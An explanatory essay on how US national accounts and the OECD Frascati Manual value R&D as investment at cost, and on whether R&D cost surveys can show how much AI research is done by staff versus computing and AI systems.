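# R&D as investment in national accounts, and the split of AI R&D spending between people and machines

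## Investment, cost and the two meanings of capital

Research and experimental development (R&D) is systematic creative work to increase knowledge or devise new uses for it. National accounts measure what a country produces, who earns the income from it and who buys it. Since 2013 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American accounts, has recorded R&D spending as investment, alongside spending on buildings and machinery. Most R&D has no sale price because the organisation that does it keeps the results, so BEA values it by adding up its costs.

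Cost records of this kind have recently attracted people who want to measure how far artificial intelligence (AI) research is automated. Companies that develop AI now use AI systems for part of their own research, and outsiders have little evidence of how large that part is. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed fourteen metrics for tracking it. One is the capital share, which is the share of AI R&D spending that goes to computing. Statisticians who call R&D an investment are also speaking of capital, but in a different sense, and keeping the two senses apart takes some basic accounting.

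### What goes into GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of what an economy produces for final users in a given period. It excludes intermediate inputs, which are goods and services that one producer buys from another and uses up in production. BEA's *Fundamental Concepts* (2019), a chapter of the agency's handbook, explains why with the example of a new car, whose price already includes the tyres that the assembly plant bought from a tyre plant. Adding the tyre plant's sales to the car plant's would count the tyres twice, and adding the sales of the rubber and metal suppliers as well would count those materials three times. Subtracting each producer's intermediate inputs from its output gives its value added, and GDP is the sum of value added across all producers. In 2007, US producers had a combined output of $26.2 trillion, while GDP was $14.5 trillion.

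A stamping press in the car plant also helps to make cars, but statisticians don't subtract its price from the year's output as they do with the tyres. The tyres leave the plant on the cars, while the press stays and will shape panels for years. Subtracting its whole price this year would treat a lasting addition to the plant as something the plant had used up. Statisticians therefore class the press as a fixed asset, which is a produced asset that its owner uses repeatedly or continuously in production for more than a year. Buying or making a fixed asset is fixed investment, which is part of GDP. BEA's fixed assets include structures, equipment and intellectual property products, a group that now contains R&D as well as software and artistic originals. The classification also depends on the buyer, so a car is consumption if a household buys it and a fixed asset if a taxi company buys it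 for its fleet.

Fixed assets lose value as they wear out and as better ones appear. This loss is called depreciation, or "consumption of fixed capital" in national accounts. GDP is "gross" because it is measured before deducting depreciation. Net domestic product is GDP minus depreciation.

Adding up the incomes earned from production gives the same total. One part is labour compensation, meaning wages and salaries plus what employers pay into pension, insurance and social insurance funds. Another part goes to government as taxes on production. The rest is gross operating surplus, the accounts' nearest equivalent to capital income, which is what the owners of a business's assets receive before depreciation is deducted. According to its glossary, BEA calculates this figure for most industries by subtracting everything else from output. The result is a rough guide to the income from machines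 and buildings, because it also includes, for instance, the income of self-employed proprietors, much of which pays for their own work.

Own-account production is output that a firm makes for its own use rather than for sale, such as special tools that an engineering firm makes for itself or software that it writes. Statisticians value it at the price of similar products or, if there is no such price, at what it cost to make. They value most R&D at cost. As BEA explains in its answers to common questions about the 2013 change, the value of R&D is in principle the present value of all the benefits it will bring, but nobody can observe those benefits in advance.

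### A firm that spends 100 on research

Suppose a firm sells goods worth 1,000 to households. It pays its employees 400 and buys materials and services worth 350 from other firms. Those costs include 100 for a research project, with 70 going to researchers' pay and 30 to purchases. The firm owns no other assets and pays no taxes on production. The research results stay useful for five years and lose 20 in value each year, starting with the first.

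| | Research as an expense | Research as an investment |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Research made for own use | – | 100 |
| Total output | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Intermediate inputs | 350 | 350 |
| Value added (contribution to GDP) | 650 | 750 |
| Labour compensation | 400 | 400 |
| Gross operating surplus | 250 | 350 |
| Depreciation of the research | – | 20 |
| Net operating surplus | 250 | 330 |

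In the first column, the research is only a cost of producing this year's goods. In the second, the firm has produced both its goods and a research asset worth 100, and GDP is higher by the full 100. The firm has not sold anything more or paid anyone more, so the whole increase goes to gross operating surplus. Net surplus, which is close to profit, rises by 80, because a depreciation charge of 20 replaces the expense of 100. BEA (2013) described the effect on business profits in the same terms when it announced the change. The firm bears a further charge of 20 in each of the next four years, so if prices hold steady, its total profit over the five years is the same under either treatment and only the timing differs. The extra 100 stays in GDP because depreciation is not deducted from it.

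The result is the same if the firm buys the research instead of doing it itself. If it pays an outside laboratory 100, the laboratory's sale already counted as output before the change, but statisticians no longer subtract that 100 from the firm's output as an intermediate input. A government laboratory's spending, by contrast, was already in GDP as government consumption, so relabelling it as investment adds nothing by itself. GDP rises only by the depreciation on the new asset, here 20, because statisticians value government services at cost, which now includes that depreciation.

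Some readers of the accounts suspected that treating R&D as investment counts it twice, since a firm does research in order to sell products that also enter GDP. BEA answers that R&D is no different in this respect from any other fixed asset. That is right, but gross measures count some of the value of fixed assets twice. For example, the price of a car has to recover part of the price of the press that shaped its panels, and GDP includes both. Net domestic product corrects for this overlap by subtracting depreciation.

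BEA also counts unsuccessful research projects as investment. It has no specific information on their value, and it compares them to dry oil wells, which also count as investment. The 100 in the table would be the same even if the project had found nothing.

### Capital as an output and capital as an input

Labour's share of value added also falls between the two columns, from 62 per cent (400 out of 650) to 53 per cent (400 out of 750). The same researchers do the same work in both columns. The share falls only because the statistician moved 100 from one heading to another, so the higher capital income is not a sign of automation.

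The mistake comes from the word "capital", which can mean either an output of production or an input to it. R&D is capital in the first sense because it produces an asset that its owner can use for years, while the machines that help people produce that asset are capital in the second. BEA's reasons for treating R&D as investment include both senses, since labour and capital produce R&D, which firms then use repeatedly in further production.

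If one laboratory spends 90 on researchers' pay and 10 on computing, and another spends 10 on pay and 90 on computing, each produces R&D worth 100 when valued at cost, and each adds 100 to national investment. Only the breakdown of costs shows how they differ. Chan and Padarath's capital share is the cost of computing for R&D divided by all R&D spending, so it is 10 per cent in the first laboratory and 90 per cent in the second. The 62 and 53 per cent above are instead shares of a whole firm's value added, which can move independently of the capital share of R&D spending.

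AI makes the distinction harder to maintain, because the same thing can be first an output of R&D and then an input to it. A company buys computers, which are fixed assets. Its researchers use them to develop a model, and the knowledge gained is an R&D asset. The company then uses the model to write code and run tests for the next model. The OECD, which publishes the guide to measuring R&D, notes that there is no standard definition yet of investment in AI as a separate asset. Such investment overlaps with computer equipment, with software and databases, and with R&D.

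### What AI research consists of

Chan and colleagues divide AI R&D into four kinds of activity, covering work on safety and security as well as on making systems more capable.

- **Ideas.** Researchers decide what is worth testing: whether a new technique might improve performance, say, or why a model behaves as it does.
- **Designing experiments.** This is largely writing and debugging code, and generating or collecting data for training and evaluation.
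- **Running experiments and training runs.** A small experiment may need no more than starting a program. In a large training run, staff have to spread the work over many machines, watch for signs of failure and sometimes intervene while it is going on.
- **Analysis.** Researchers interpret the results, which feed the next round of ideas.

The division roughly follows Owen (2024), who interviewed researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*. The researchers judged engineering tasks easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and expected near-term automation to centre on coding. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a finer breakdown. It lists more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgement, and it presents the list as a first attempt.

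Automation here means using AI to carry out some or all of the R&D process, from asking a model for hypotheses to handing the whole sequence to a team of AI agents. The tasks can also change. As agents take over the coding, people may spend more of their day checking whether experiments were properly designed and run.

AI R&D uses computing in two ways. Researchers use it to run experiments and train models, which took a great deal of computing even when people wrote all the code. It also runs the models that now do some of the researchers' work. A chemistry laboratory can easily separate its spending on reactors from its spending on chemists. This is harder for an AI company, because the same chips may be used for experiments and for automating researchers' work at different times of day, and both uses can be recorded as computing.

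### Why the extent of automation matters

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people drove every step of AI R&D for most of the field's history, and the company now delegates a growing share of it to its own models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Chan, Winter et al., 2026) collects figures from AI companies. At Anthropic, AI systems' share of approved code rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The proportion of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. OpenAI and Google report that their staff use AI in nearly all technical work, but they give no comparable percentage.

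The main worry, which gives the paper its title, is that AI systems could do the research that produces better AI systems. Each generation would then enlarge the effective workforce for the next, and years of progress might fit into months. Whether that would happen depends partly on what economists call the returns to research effort, written *r*. This quantity compares the growth in effective research labour, once AI does all the work, with the rising difficulty of finding new improvements. If *r* is below 1, progress fades; if it is 1, progress continues at the same rate; and if it is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. The paper cites central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, with wide uncertainty.

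Better estimates of *r* would need data on how companies divide their R&D spending among people, computing for experiments and computing for running AI systems that do research. The division also matters because experiments may need ever more computing as the largest models grow. If they do, the limited evidence suggests that a shortage of computing would hold back progress no matter how many automated researchers a company could run.

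The other concern is oversight. AI might give researchers more time or better tools to check results. It might equally produce more code and experiments than a shrinking staff can review. A company deciding how many reviewers it needs, or a government deciding what companies must report, would want to know how much of the work has already moved from people to AI.

The published figures do not settle that. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the August figure as the share of work that Claude, Anthropic's model, "leads". Leading a piece of research, writing most of its code and receiving a task rating from 0 to 5 are three different measures. The 26 per cent comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes three measures for the public to follow: how much AI R&D the AI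 itself performs, how well people oversee its agents and how the company allocates its computing. Anthropic devised these measures itself, and they describe one company.

Money is a useful common unit, and companies already track their R&D spending for budgets and taxes. National statisticians have spent decades working out what to include in that spending and how to value it. Their aim was to value the asset that research creates, so it did not matter whether a person or a machine had done the work. Can the same records be used to measure how much of the research was done by people and how much by machines?

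## What the Frascati Manual counts as R&D and as its cost

Most of what statisticians know about R&D spending comes from surveys that ask organisations how much they spent and on what. In June 1963 the OECD met national experts in Frascati, Italy, to agree on a standard way of running these surveys, and the resulting guide became known as the Frascati Manual. The current edition, the seventh, is the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). The System of National Accounts, the international standard that national statisticians follow, takes its definition of R&D from the manual.

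The OECD has since added guidance on software, including machine learning. The draft, *Implications of software development for R&D measurement*, came out in February 2025 and the final version on 30 June. When the draft appeared, the OECD's working party had no plans to revise the whole manual. In September 2025, the OECD and the European Commission released a framework for measuring investment in AI. According to *Measuring AI investment*, the framework covers complementary assets as well as R&D, so its totals include more than AI R&D.

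### Five criteria

The definition of R&D as systematic creative work comes from the manual, which divides R&D into three types. Basic research has no particular use in view, while applied research aims at a practical goal. Experimental development draws on existing knowledge to make new or better products and processes, and produces further knowledge on the way. To count as any of these, an activity has to meet all five of the following criteria:

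- Novel: the findings must be new to the business and not already in use in its industry. Copying and reverse engineering do not count.
- Creative: the project must aim at new concepts or ideas, which rules out routine changes to products.
- Uncertain: at the outset, nobody can be sure of the result, or of the time and money it will take.
- Systematic: the organisation plans the work, budgets for it and keeps records.
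- Transferable or reproducible: other researchers must be able to use the results. A company may keep them secret, but they cannot exist only in someone's head. Failed projects can meet this criterion too.

According to the OECD, "a human input is inherent to creativity in R&D", so every R&D project needs a researcher. Read literally, this rule excludes any project that AI systems conceived and carried out entirely by themselves, whatever it discovered. The project's costs would disappear from the R&D statistics instead of moving from pay to computing.

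Current AI research probably does not reach that point. In business surveys, a person who plans or oversees an R&D project counts as a researcher. By that definition, even the 26 per cent of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision would involve a researcher. The OECD draft raises a more immediate problem. Automation could turn much of machine learning development into routine work, which does not count as R&D. Measured R&D spending could therefore fall as automation advances, even if the pace of discovery did not slow.

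### Where AI work falls

The criteria apply to whole projects. Routine work, such as writing software to record readings from laboratory equipment, counts if an R&D project needs it. Ordinary coding for an AI research project therefore counts too, whether a person or an AI agent does it. If the software also has other uses, the company should report only the share of its cost that is for R&D.

Applied to the work of an AI company, the manual and the draft guidance give roughly these results:

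| Work | Is it R&D? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a new training method | Yes | New algorithms based on new techniques count |
| Final training run for a new model | At least partly | Experimental development counts, but making a finished product does not |
| Routine fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular use) | No | Customisation counts only if it adds knowledge that significantly improves the original program |
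| Evaluation | Sometimes | Tests that resolve technical uncertainty count, but routine tests do not, even if R&D staff run them |
| Data labelling | Sometimes | Preparing data counts only as an integral and exclusive part of an R&D project |
| Product engineering | Mostly no | Adding features with known methods does not count, nor does routine maintenance |

A project can be uncertain even if its techniques are familiar. An Australian government example for companies claiming tax relief describes a fictional firm that trains a model to predict soil moisture from satellite images and weather data. The firm trains the model repeatedly on different combinations of variables. The training runs qualify as an experiment because no expert could have predicted which combination would work.

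The final training run is the hardest to classify. The manual counts a prototype as R&D as long as the main purpose is to make further improvements. A pilot plant, which tests a process before full production, counts as long as its main purpose is to gain experience and collect technical data, even if the company sells what it produces. The manual is stricter about the first of a new line of nuclear power stations or icebreakers. These may use almost entirely existing technology and also go into ordinary service, so only the additional costs of their experimental features are R&D.

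A large training run resembles both cases. The company learns whether its methods work at a new scale, and it also gets a model to sell. Under the draft guidance, building and training a model is in most cases experimental development at best. Suppose a laboratory spends 100 on researchers, 200 on computing for experiments and 100 on computing for the final run. Computing is 75 per cent of its R&D spending if the final run counts as R&D (300 out of 400), but 67 per cent if it does not (200 out of 300).

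Evaluation also may or may not count as R&D. The draft compares it to the last stage of drug testing before approval, phase 3 clinical trials, which the manual treats as R&D by convention. The UK tax authority asks whether the results feed back into development or only confirm that a finished product works. By that test, looking for weaknesses in a half-trained model is R&D, but running standard benchmarks on a release-ready model is not. Devising a new evaluation method can itself be R&D.

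Applying these distinctions requires detailed records, which some companies do not keep. Amazon told the US securities regulator that any dividing line between its R&D and its other development work would be imprecise. The OECD's draft cites this correspondence as a possible sign of a wider problem, in which companies report all their technology work as R&D or decline to answer surveys.

### What counts as a cost

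The manual first distinguishes intramural R&D, which an organisation does itself regardless of who funds it, from extramural R&D, which it pays others to do. National totals include only intramural spending, because adding both would count contracted research twice.

A supplier's work is extramural R&D for the customer only if the work is itself R&D. An AI company that pays a university to develop a new training method is buying R&D. If it pays a firm to label data by a known procedure, or rents computers for its experiments, the payments are costs of its intramural R&D.

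Intramural spending has three parts. Labour costs are what an organisation spends on its own R&D staff, including bonuses, stock options, pension contributions and payroll taxes. Other current costs cover what else it uses within the year, such as materials, electricity, short-term software licences, rented buildings and equipment, and a share of overheads. Capital expenditure is spending on assets used for R&D for more than a year, such as laboratories, machinery and longer-lived software. The manual counts capital expenditure in full when the organisation buys the asset, and leaves out depreciation because including it would count the asset twice.

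Labour costs do not cover all the people, and other current costs include both people and machines. Contractors who work on a company's research projects fall under other current costs, although the manual recommends showing them as a separate item. Cleaners, security guards and the staff of a central computer department also fall under other current costs, even if the company employs them, as does rented computing. Computers that the company buys are capital expenditure. Software is capital expenditure if the company will use it for more than a year, and otherwise falls under other current costs.

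Internal inference, meaning an AI company's use of its own models, is even harder to identify in R&D costs. If a company pays another firm for access to a coding model, the fee is a current cost of its R&D. But when it runs its own model on its own chips, there is no such fee, and the costs appear only as electricity, overheads and the earlier purchase of the chips.

### Counting the people

Surveys also count R&D personnel, whom the manual divides into researchers, technicians and other supporting staff. These names can mislead, because in most businesses the researchers are engineers, programmers and managers who plan and run development projects. Technicians carry out technical tasks under the researchers' guidance, and may include a junior programmer or data scientist. Supporting staff do the project's clerical and administrative work.

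The manual separates a company's own employees from outside contributors such as contractors. Statisticians publish both the number of people involved and the full-time equivalent, which adds up the time they spend on R&D. Two people who each spend half their working time on R&D count as two people but one full-time equivalent.

An AI agent adds nothing to either count. If agents replace junior programmers, the number of technicians falls. If the programmers stay and supervise the agents, the total does not change, although some of them might now count as researchers. The personnel figures could therefore not reflect a large change in who does the work.

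### Buying chips and renting them

The rule on capital expenditure can make two identical research programmes look very different. Suppose two laboratories each pay their researchers 100 a year and use the same number of chips for three years. One buys its chips for 300 at the start. The other rents them for 110 a year, which includes the supplier's profit. Leaving electricity aside, the manual gives these figures:

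| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's R&D spending | 400 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| Computing as a share of it | 75% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Renter's R&D spending | 210 | 210 | 210 | 630 |
| Computing as a share of it | 52% | 52% | 52% | 52% |

Over the three years together, the two laboratories' figures are almost the same. But anyone who took the yearly computing share as a sign of automation would conclude that the buyer had automated most of its research in the first year and abandoned the attempt in the second. Counting depreciation instead of the purchase would give the buyer spending of 200 and a computing share of 50 per cent every year.

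A company that buys some chips every year has smaller swings. But if its purchases are growing quickly, they will exceed the depreciation on its existing chips, and its computing share will be higher than its current use of computing would justify. Only capital expenditure for R&D counts, so if the company also expects to use the chips to serve customers, it must estimate the R&D portion when it buys them and report only that.

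The rule suits a survey of what organisations spent in a given year. National accountants instead need the yearly cost of using equipment, so they adjust for the difference when they convert R&D spending into investment.

### The US business survey

In the United States, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) and the Census Bureau run the Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey. According to NCSES, the survey samples 46,000 companies, about 21,000 of them known to do R&D.

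The survey's main total treats capital differently from the manual's. NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey 2022* (2024) explains that a company's R&D expense excludes purchases of long-lived assets but includes their depreciation. Companies report the purchases separately.

Businesses carried out $722 billion of R&D in the United States in 2023, according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*. That was 4.4 per cent more than in 2022. Some companies revised their reporting to remove spending that did not meet the definition of R&D, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. Without these revisions, the growth would have been higher. SSTI's *Useful Stats* gives a total of $765 billion for 2024.

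The cost breakdown for 2023 comes from NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*. The figures below combine R&D that companies did and paid for themselves with R&D that they did for others, but exclude R&D that they contracted out.

| Cost | Billion dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries, wages and benefits | 387.6 | 53.7% |
| Stock-based compensation | 84.7 | 11.7% |
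| Leased and temporary staff, including on-site contractors | 30.6 | 4.2% |
| Materials and supplies | 45.5 | 6.3% |
| Depreciation and amortisation | 26.6 | 3.7% |
| Leased facilities and equipment | 11.9 | 1.7% |
| Equipment treated as a current expense | 11.8 | 1.6% |
| Other purchased services | 25.3 | 3.5% |
| Royalties and licence fees | 4.5 | 0.6% |
| All other costs | 93.2 | 12.9% |
| Total | 721.8 | 100% |

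Employees' pay, including stock, is 65 per cent of the total, and adding leased and temporary staff brings the share spent on people to 70 per cent. The three lines for depreciation, leases and equipment add up to only 7 per cent, and they cover buildings and laboratory equipment as well as computers.

No line shows computing separately. A company might record rented computing as leased equipment, as a purchased service or under "all other costs". Even if purchased services, "all other costs" and the three equipment lines consisted entirely of computing, it would be only 23 per cent of the total, so the true figure must be well below that. This gives a baseline for American business as a whole, although the average includes the AI companies.

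Counting purchases instead of depreciation hardly changes the national total. In 2023 companies spent $38.0 billion on long-lived assets for R&D in the United States. Replacing the $26.6 billion of depreciation with these purchases, as the manual requires, raises the total by less than 2 per cent. Thousands of companies buy equipment in different years, so the peaks and troughs in their spending largely cancel out, as they would not for a single laboratory.

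The figures for capital are also less reliable than their precision implies. According to the OECD draft, the survey recorded $16.2 billion of long-lived software for R&D in 2021 but only $2.7 billion in 2023. The fall probably reflects changes in reporting more than changes in research. The OECD suspects that companies tend to think only of physical assets unless the questionnaire mentions software.

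NCSES counted 2.13 million R&D employees in the United States in 2023, equivalent to 1.95 million working on R&D full time. About 1.44 million of the employees were researchers, 502,000 were technicians and 187,000 were support staff. For R&D, companies also used about 280,000 leased and temporary workers who were not on their payrolls.

The survey asks companies what percentage of their R&D was for AI. In 2023, AI accounted for $62.4 billion, or about 10 per cent, of the R&D that companies both paid for and carried out in the United States, and for another $2.4 billion of the R&D that they did for others. Both estimates are weak, because more than half of each rests on adjustments for companies that did not answer. They also overlap with the much larger figure for software, since a company can count the same project as both AI and software. NCSES's published totals do not divide AI R&D between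 pay and computing, and they have no category for research that AI systems carried out.

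## How US accounts came to record R&D as investment in 2013

American R&D surveys began in 1953. For the next sixty years, the national accounts treated the spending in those surveys as a running cost if a business paid for it, and as consumption if a government or nonprofit organisation did. As Moylan and Okubo (2020) explain in *The Evolving Treatment of R&D in the U.S. National Economic Accounts*, the accounts showed only part of the country's R&D. BEA treated research that one firm bought from another as an intermediate input. When a firm did its own research, the accounts mixed its researchers' pay with the rest of its pay and showed no research output.

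Business accountants also expense research, because no single project is certain to pay off. But the national accounts were inconsistent on this point. They already counted mineral exploration as investment, including dry holes, and added software in 1999.

The 1993 System of National Accounts (SNA) was similarly inconsistent. It described R&D as "inherently investment" but did not record it as such. To do so, statisticians would have needed clear criteria for separating R&D from similar activities, such as staff training and market research. They would also have needed ways to identify the resulting assets, value them meaningfully and estimate how fast they depreciate. The 1993 SNA described these requirements as too hard to meet in practice.

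Aspden (2005) argued for change on behalf of an international expert group in *Extending the Asset Boundary to Include Research and Development*. According to that paper, the drafters of the 1993 edition had almost decided to include R&D, but late worries about where to draw the boundary stopped them. The standard still recognised "patented entities" as assets, because patents plainly earned income for their owners. But it did not treat them as products of research, so they entered the balance sheet with no record of their production.

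### Twenty years of trial accounts

The 1993 SNA encouraged countries to experiment in satellite accounts, which sit beside the main accounts and let statisticians test a new treatment without changing GDP. BEA had started work on R&D in 1992 and published its first R&D satellite account in 1994. The account covered research in every field. BEA assumed that a project took a year to finish and treated unfinished research as a kind of inventory, like a half-built machine. It estimated that counting R&D as investment would have added almost 9 per cent to the net wealth of American government and business in 1992.

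A 2002 study by BEA economists examined how treating R&D as investment would affect GDP, income and saving. The next full satellite account, in 2006, made two lasting changes: it treated whoever paid for the research as its owner, instead of whoever performed it, and it dropped the one-year delay. Its main estimates put investment in R&D at $276.5 billion in 2002. Counting R&D as investment made annual GDP an average of 2.5 per cent higher over the years 1959 to 2002. It also raised the national saving rate for 2002 from 14 to 16 per cent, because money spent on an asset counts as saved.

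The 2007 update broke the figures down by industry. It also removed an overlap with software and added a profit margin to research that firms bought, because the surveys recorded only the seller's costs. The 2010 update extended the estimates to 2007 and showed how much the old treatment had distorted the figures for some industries. Counting R&D as investment raised drug manufacturers' share of the growth in private industry's value added from 0.5 per cent to 1.9 per cent.

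Other countries had been working on the same problems. Aspden's expert group concluded in 2005 that statisticians could overcome the obstacles listed in 1993 reasonably well. Surveys based on the Frascati Manual already gave many countries better data on R&D than they had on some intangible assets in their accounts. The group warned against holding R&D to a higher standard than those assets. The next edition of the SNA, in 2008, recommended recording R&D spending as investment. The OECD's *Handbook on Deriving Capital Measures of Intellectual Property Products* notes that this was the first edition to do so explicitly.

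BEA made the change on 31 July 2013, in one of its comprehensive revisions, which take place about every five years. The Joint Economic Committee's *Improving the Measurement of Gross Domestic Product*, written for the US Congress that month, called it the biggest revision since the addition of software. The revision also created the category of intellectual property products, which now includes R&D.

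BEA carried the new treatment back to 1929, well before the surveys began. It estimated business R&D before 1953 mainly from the number of scientists and engineers that firms employed (Crawford, Lee and colleagues, 2014, *Measuring R&D in the National Economic Accounting System*). It also added an adjustment for the Manhattan Project, based on a published history of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Estimates based on headcounts may give a fair idea of how much research firms did, but they can't show whether equipment's share of the cost was growing.

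### From survey returns to an asset

For later years, BEA starts with what each organisation spent on the R&D it performed. The main sources are surveys run by the National Science Foundation (NSF), which includes NCSES. They cover businesses, universities, federal agencies and state governments, and record who did the research and who paid for it.

BEA then adjusts the returns to fit the national accounts:

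- It converts financial years to calendar years.
- It replaces the depreciation that companies report on their equipment with its own estimate of how much value the equipment lost.
- It takes imports and exports of R&D from its own trade statistics, because the business survey misses imports and captures only some exports. It leaves out routine testing services, which those statistics include.
- In its industry accounts, it assigns research to the industry of the site where the work takes place. The NSF survey instead puts all of a company's R&D in one industry.

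In 2013 BEA also took out research on software, which it already counted as software investment.

BEA then separates own-account research, which organisations do for themselves, from research they buy. It adds a profit margin to the cost of the research that businesses sold, and subtracts those sales from the total to find own-account research. It bases the margin on profits in a group of professional and technical services that includes commercial laboratories. Own-account research made up $115.6 billion of the $210.8 billion that private business invested in R&D in 2007, or 55 per cent. By 2009 its share was 45 per cent, although a change of survey in 2008 makes the years harder to compare. Purchased research made up the rest, and BEA estimated its value largely from the seller's costs.

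Finally, BEA records the spending as investment by the owner and adds it to the owner's stock of R&D, which then depreciates. It records the investment when the owner spends the money, even if the first product is years away. BEA argues that R&D counts as investment because, like a building, it keeps providing services to its owner long after the purchase.

The published accounts omit much of the information in the survey returns. BEA's annual table breaks down private R&D investment by industry, with separate lines for industries such as drug and semiconductor manufacturing, but not by type of cost. When R&D moved into the main accounts, BEA stopped publishing estimates of R&D output by performer and splitting each industry's investment between own-account and purchased research. The split between spending on people and spending on machines has to come from the surveys.

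### Why the funder counts as the owner

Every asset in the accounts needs an owner, because its depreciation reduces the owner's income. Assigning the same research to a different owner changes measures such as corporate profits and each sector's saving. But ownership is hard to identify, because most companies' books don't show research as an asset and patents cover only some of it. According to Crawford and colleagues, BEA chose to treat the funder as the owner because funders usually keep at least some rights to the results and benefit economically from them.

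This works well for ordinary contracts. If a drug company pays a laboratory 100 to test compounds and keeps the results, the drug company owns the asset, but the laboratory still records its payroll and equipment as its own costs. The investment and the inputs that produced it are therefore in different companies, and often in different industries. Comparing a company's R&D assets with its research staff could be badly misleading if the company buys or sells much research.

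Federal grants fit the rule less well. When a government agency buys research, it normally keeps the results, but a grant to a university can benefit both the university and the government. BEA counts both purchases and grants as federal investment because it assumes the government receives the main benefit on behalf of the public. If a university patents a grant-funded discovery, the university collects the licence fees, but BEA charges the depreciation to the government.

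The surveys have distinguished grants from purchases only since 2010, so BEA could not apply a rule based on that distinction to earlier years. The convention keeps the series consistent, but it does not reliably show who controls the knowledge. It also moved spending between levels of government, because federally funded research at public universities, which are state institutions, now counts as federal investment.

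Multinational groups are even harder to account for. In *Looking Ahead*, a BEA presentation on the coming revision, Moulton (2011) pointed out that a company can use the same research in several places at once and move knowledge between its units without any transaction. Suppose an American group's Canadian subsidiary pays for and develops a new process in Canada, and the group's factories in Ohio then use it without paying. Trade statisticians have no transaction to record. BEA excludes research that foreign affiliates of American companies perform abroad, so the process does not count as an American asset, even though the Ohio factories depend on it. For such groups, national R&D investment reflects where a company did and paid for its research more than where it uses the results.

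### The effect on GDP

In 2011 Moulton used the satellite account to estimate what the change would do to GDP for 2007:

| | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| GDP for 2007 as then published | 14,061.8 |
| Plus business investment in R&D, own-account and purchased | 269.6 |
| Minus overlap with software | 23.6 |
| Plus depreciation of government and nonprofit R&D | 103.1 |
| GDP with R&D as investment | 14,410.9 |

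Recording R&D as investment raised GDP by $349.1 billion, or 2.5 per cent. Business research adds its full value to GDP, but government and nonprofit research adds only its depreciation. A week before the revision, BEA (2013) gave a rounded estimate of $300 billion for the same year.

BEA published the results in its *Survey of Current Business* (2013). The full revision raised GDP for 2012 by $559.8 billion, to $16.2 trillion, and changes in definitions accounted for $526.0 billion of the increase. Moylan and Okubo attribute $396.7 billion to R&D, about 2.5 per cent of pre-revision GDP and 71 per cent of the total increase. They also call this figure total R&D investment, but their table gives it as the revision to GDP, and the two differ because of how government research enters GDP. Depreciation of government research was a substantial part of the increase. BEA raised depreciation on defence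 assets alone by $62.6 billion for 2012, citing the new treatment of R&D.

The effect on growth was much smaller. Together, all the changes in the revision raised BEA's estimate of average growth between 1929 and 2012 by 0.1 percentage points, to 3.3 per cent a year after inflation. In the 2002 study, which covered only R&D, the increase for 1961 to 2000 was also 0.1 points.

Adding something to GDP raises the growth rate only if the addition grows faster than the rest of GDP. By Moylan and Okubo's figures, treating R&D as investment accounted for 1.7 per cent of GDP in 1959 and 2.4 per cent in 2012. Spread over 53 years, that rise adds less than 0.02 percentage points to annual growth in current dollars. In the 2010 update of the satellite accounts, R&D accounted for 7.1 per cent of GDP growth between 2002 and 2007. Readers could easily mistake this larger figure for the effect of including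 R&D on the growth rate, but any growing part of GDP accounts for some of its growth, even if including it leaves the overall rate unchanged.

### Should research that fails count?

BEA compared failed research to dry wells, and in the 1994 account it assumed that the returns from successful projects are enough to pay for the failures. The 2008 SNA also counts failures, allowing statisticians to value R&D at the sum of its costs, "including the cost of unsuccessful R&D". The Australian statistics office, the ABS, quotes this passage in its guidance.

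Suppose a company runs ten projects at a cost of 10 each, and only one produces a useful drug. The company couldn't have known in advance which project would work, so the drug's cost includes the nine failures and comes to 100. If the company expects to recover less than 100 from such a programme, it has no commercial reason to start. For a company with many projects, or for a whole economy, cost is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the research was worth to the people who paid for it.

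The argument is much weaker for a company that stakes most of its budget on one project, or for an industry in which everyone pursues the same mistaken idea. In either case, BEA records the full cost and depreciates it at the usual rate, whatever the researchers find. The comparison with dry wells shows that BEA treats different kinds of investment consistently, not that a particular failure was worth what it cost.

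### Benefits that go to other people

Research also differs from a machine because many firms can use the same knowledge at once. Aspden reports an example from the economist Leo Sveikauskas. In 1987 a company introduced the first statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and did pioneering work to show that statins were safe and reduced deaths from heart disease. Other firms then developed better versions, and one of these came to dominate the market. The first company's research was still useful to the whole industry, but a competitor was earning most of the profit.

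These benefits, which economists call spillovers, are probably large. Moylan and Okubo cite past studies in which the average return on R&D was 20 to 30 per cent for the firm that did it and 30 to 80 per cent for society as a whole. The 2002 study assumed 25 per cent for the firm and another 25 per cent for everyone else, which would mean half the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for the research.

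National accountants argue that an asset's value is its value to its owner, and that GDP already includes spillovers. If a competitor learns from someone else's research and makes higher profits, those profits count in the competitor's value added. This is a good answer to the charge that GDP leaves out the benefits of spillovers.

The stock of R&D in the accounts is less satisfactory as a measure of how much knowledge a country has, because it measures what owners can still expect to earn from their research. R&D depreciates in the accounts partly because competitors learn what the owner knows. The first statin maker's asset lost value as rivals caught up, even though the medical knowledge was as useful as before and more firms were using it. The stock may therefore fall while the research becomes more useful to everyone else.

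### Why research and not training?

Staff training, like R&D, can bring benefits for years, and the 1993 SNA named both as activities that resemble investment. The 2008 edition accepted R&D as investment but not training. R&D already had a definition and decades of survey data from the Frascati Manual. Training did not get comparable consideration because the group in charge of the update had ruled out any discussion of treating people's skills as assets.

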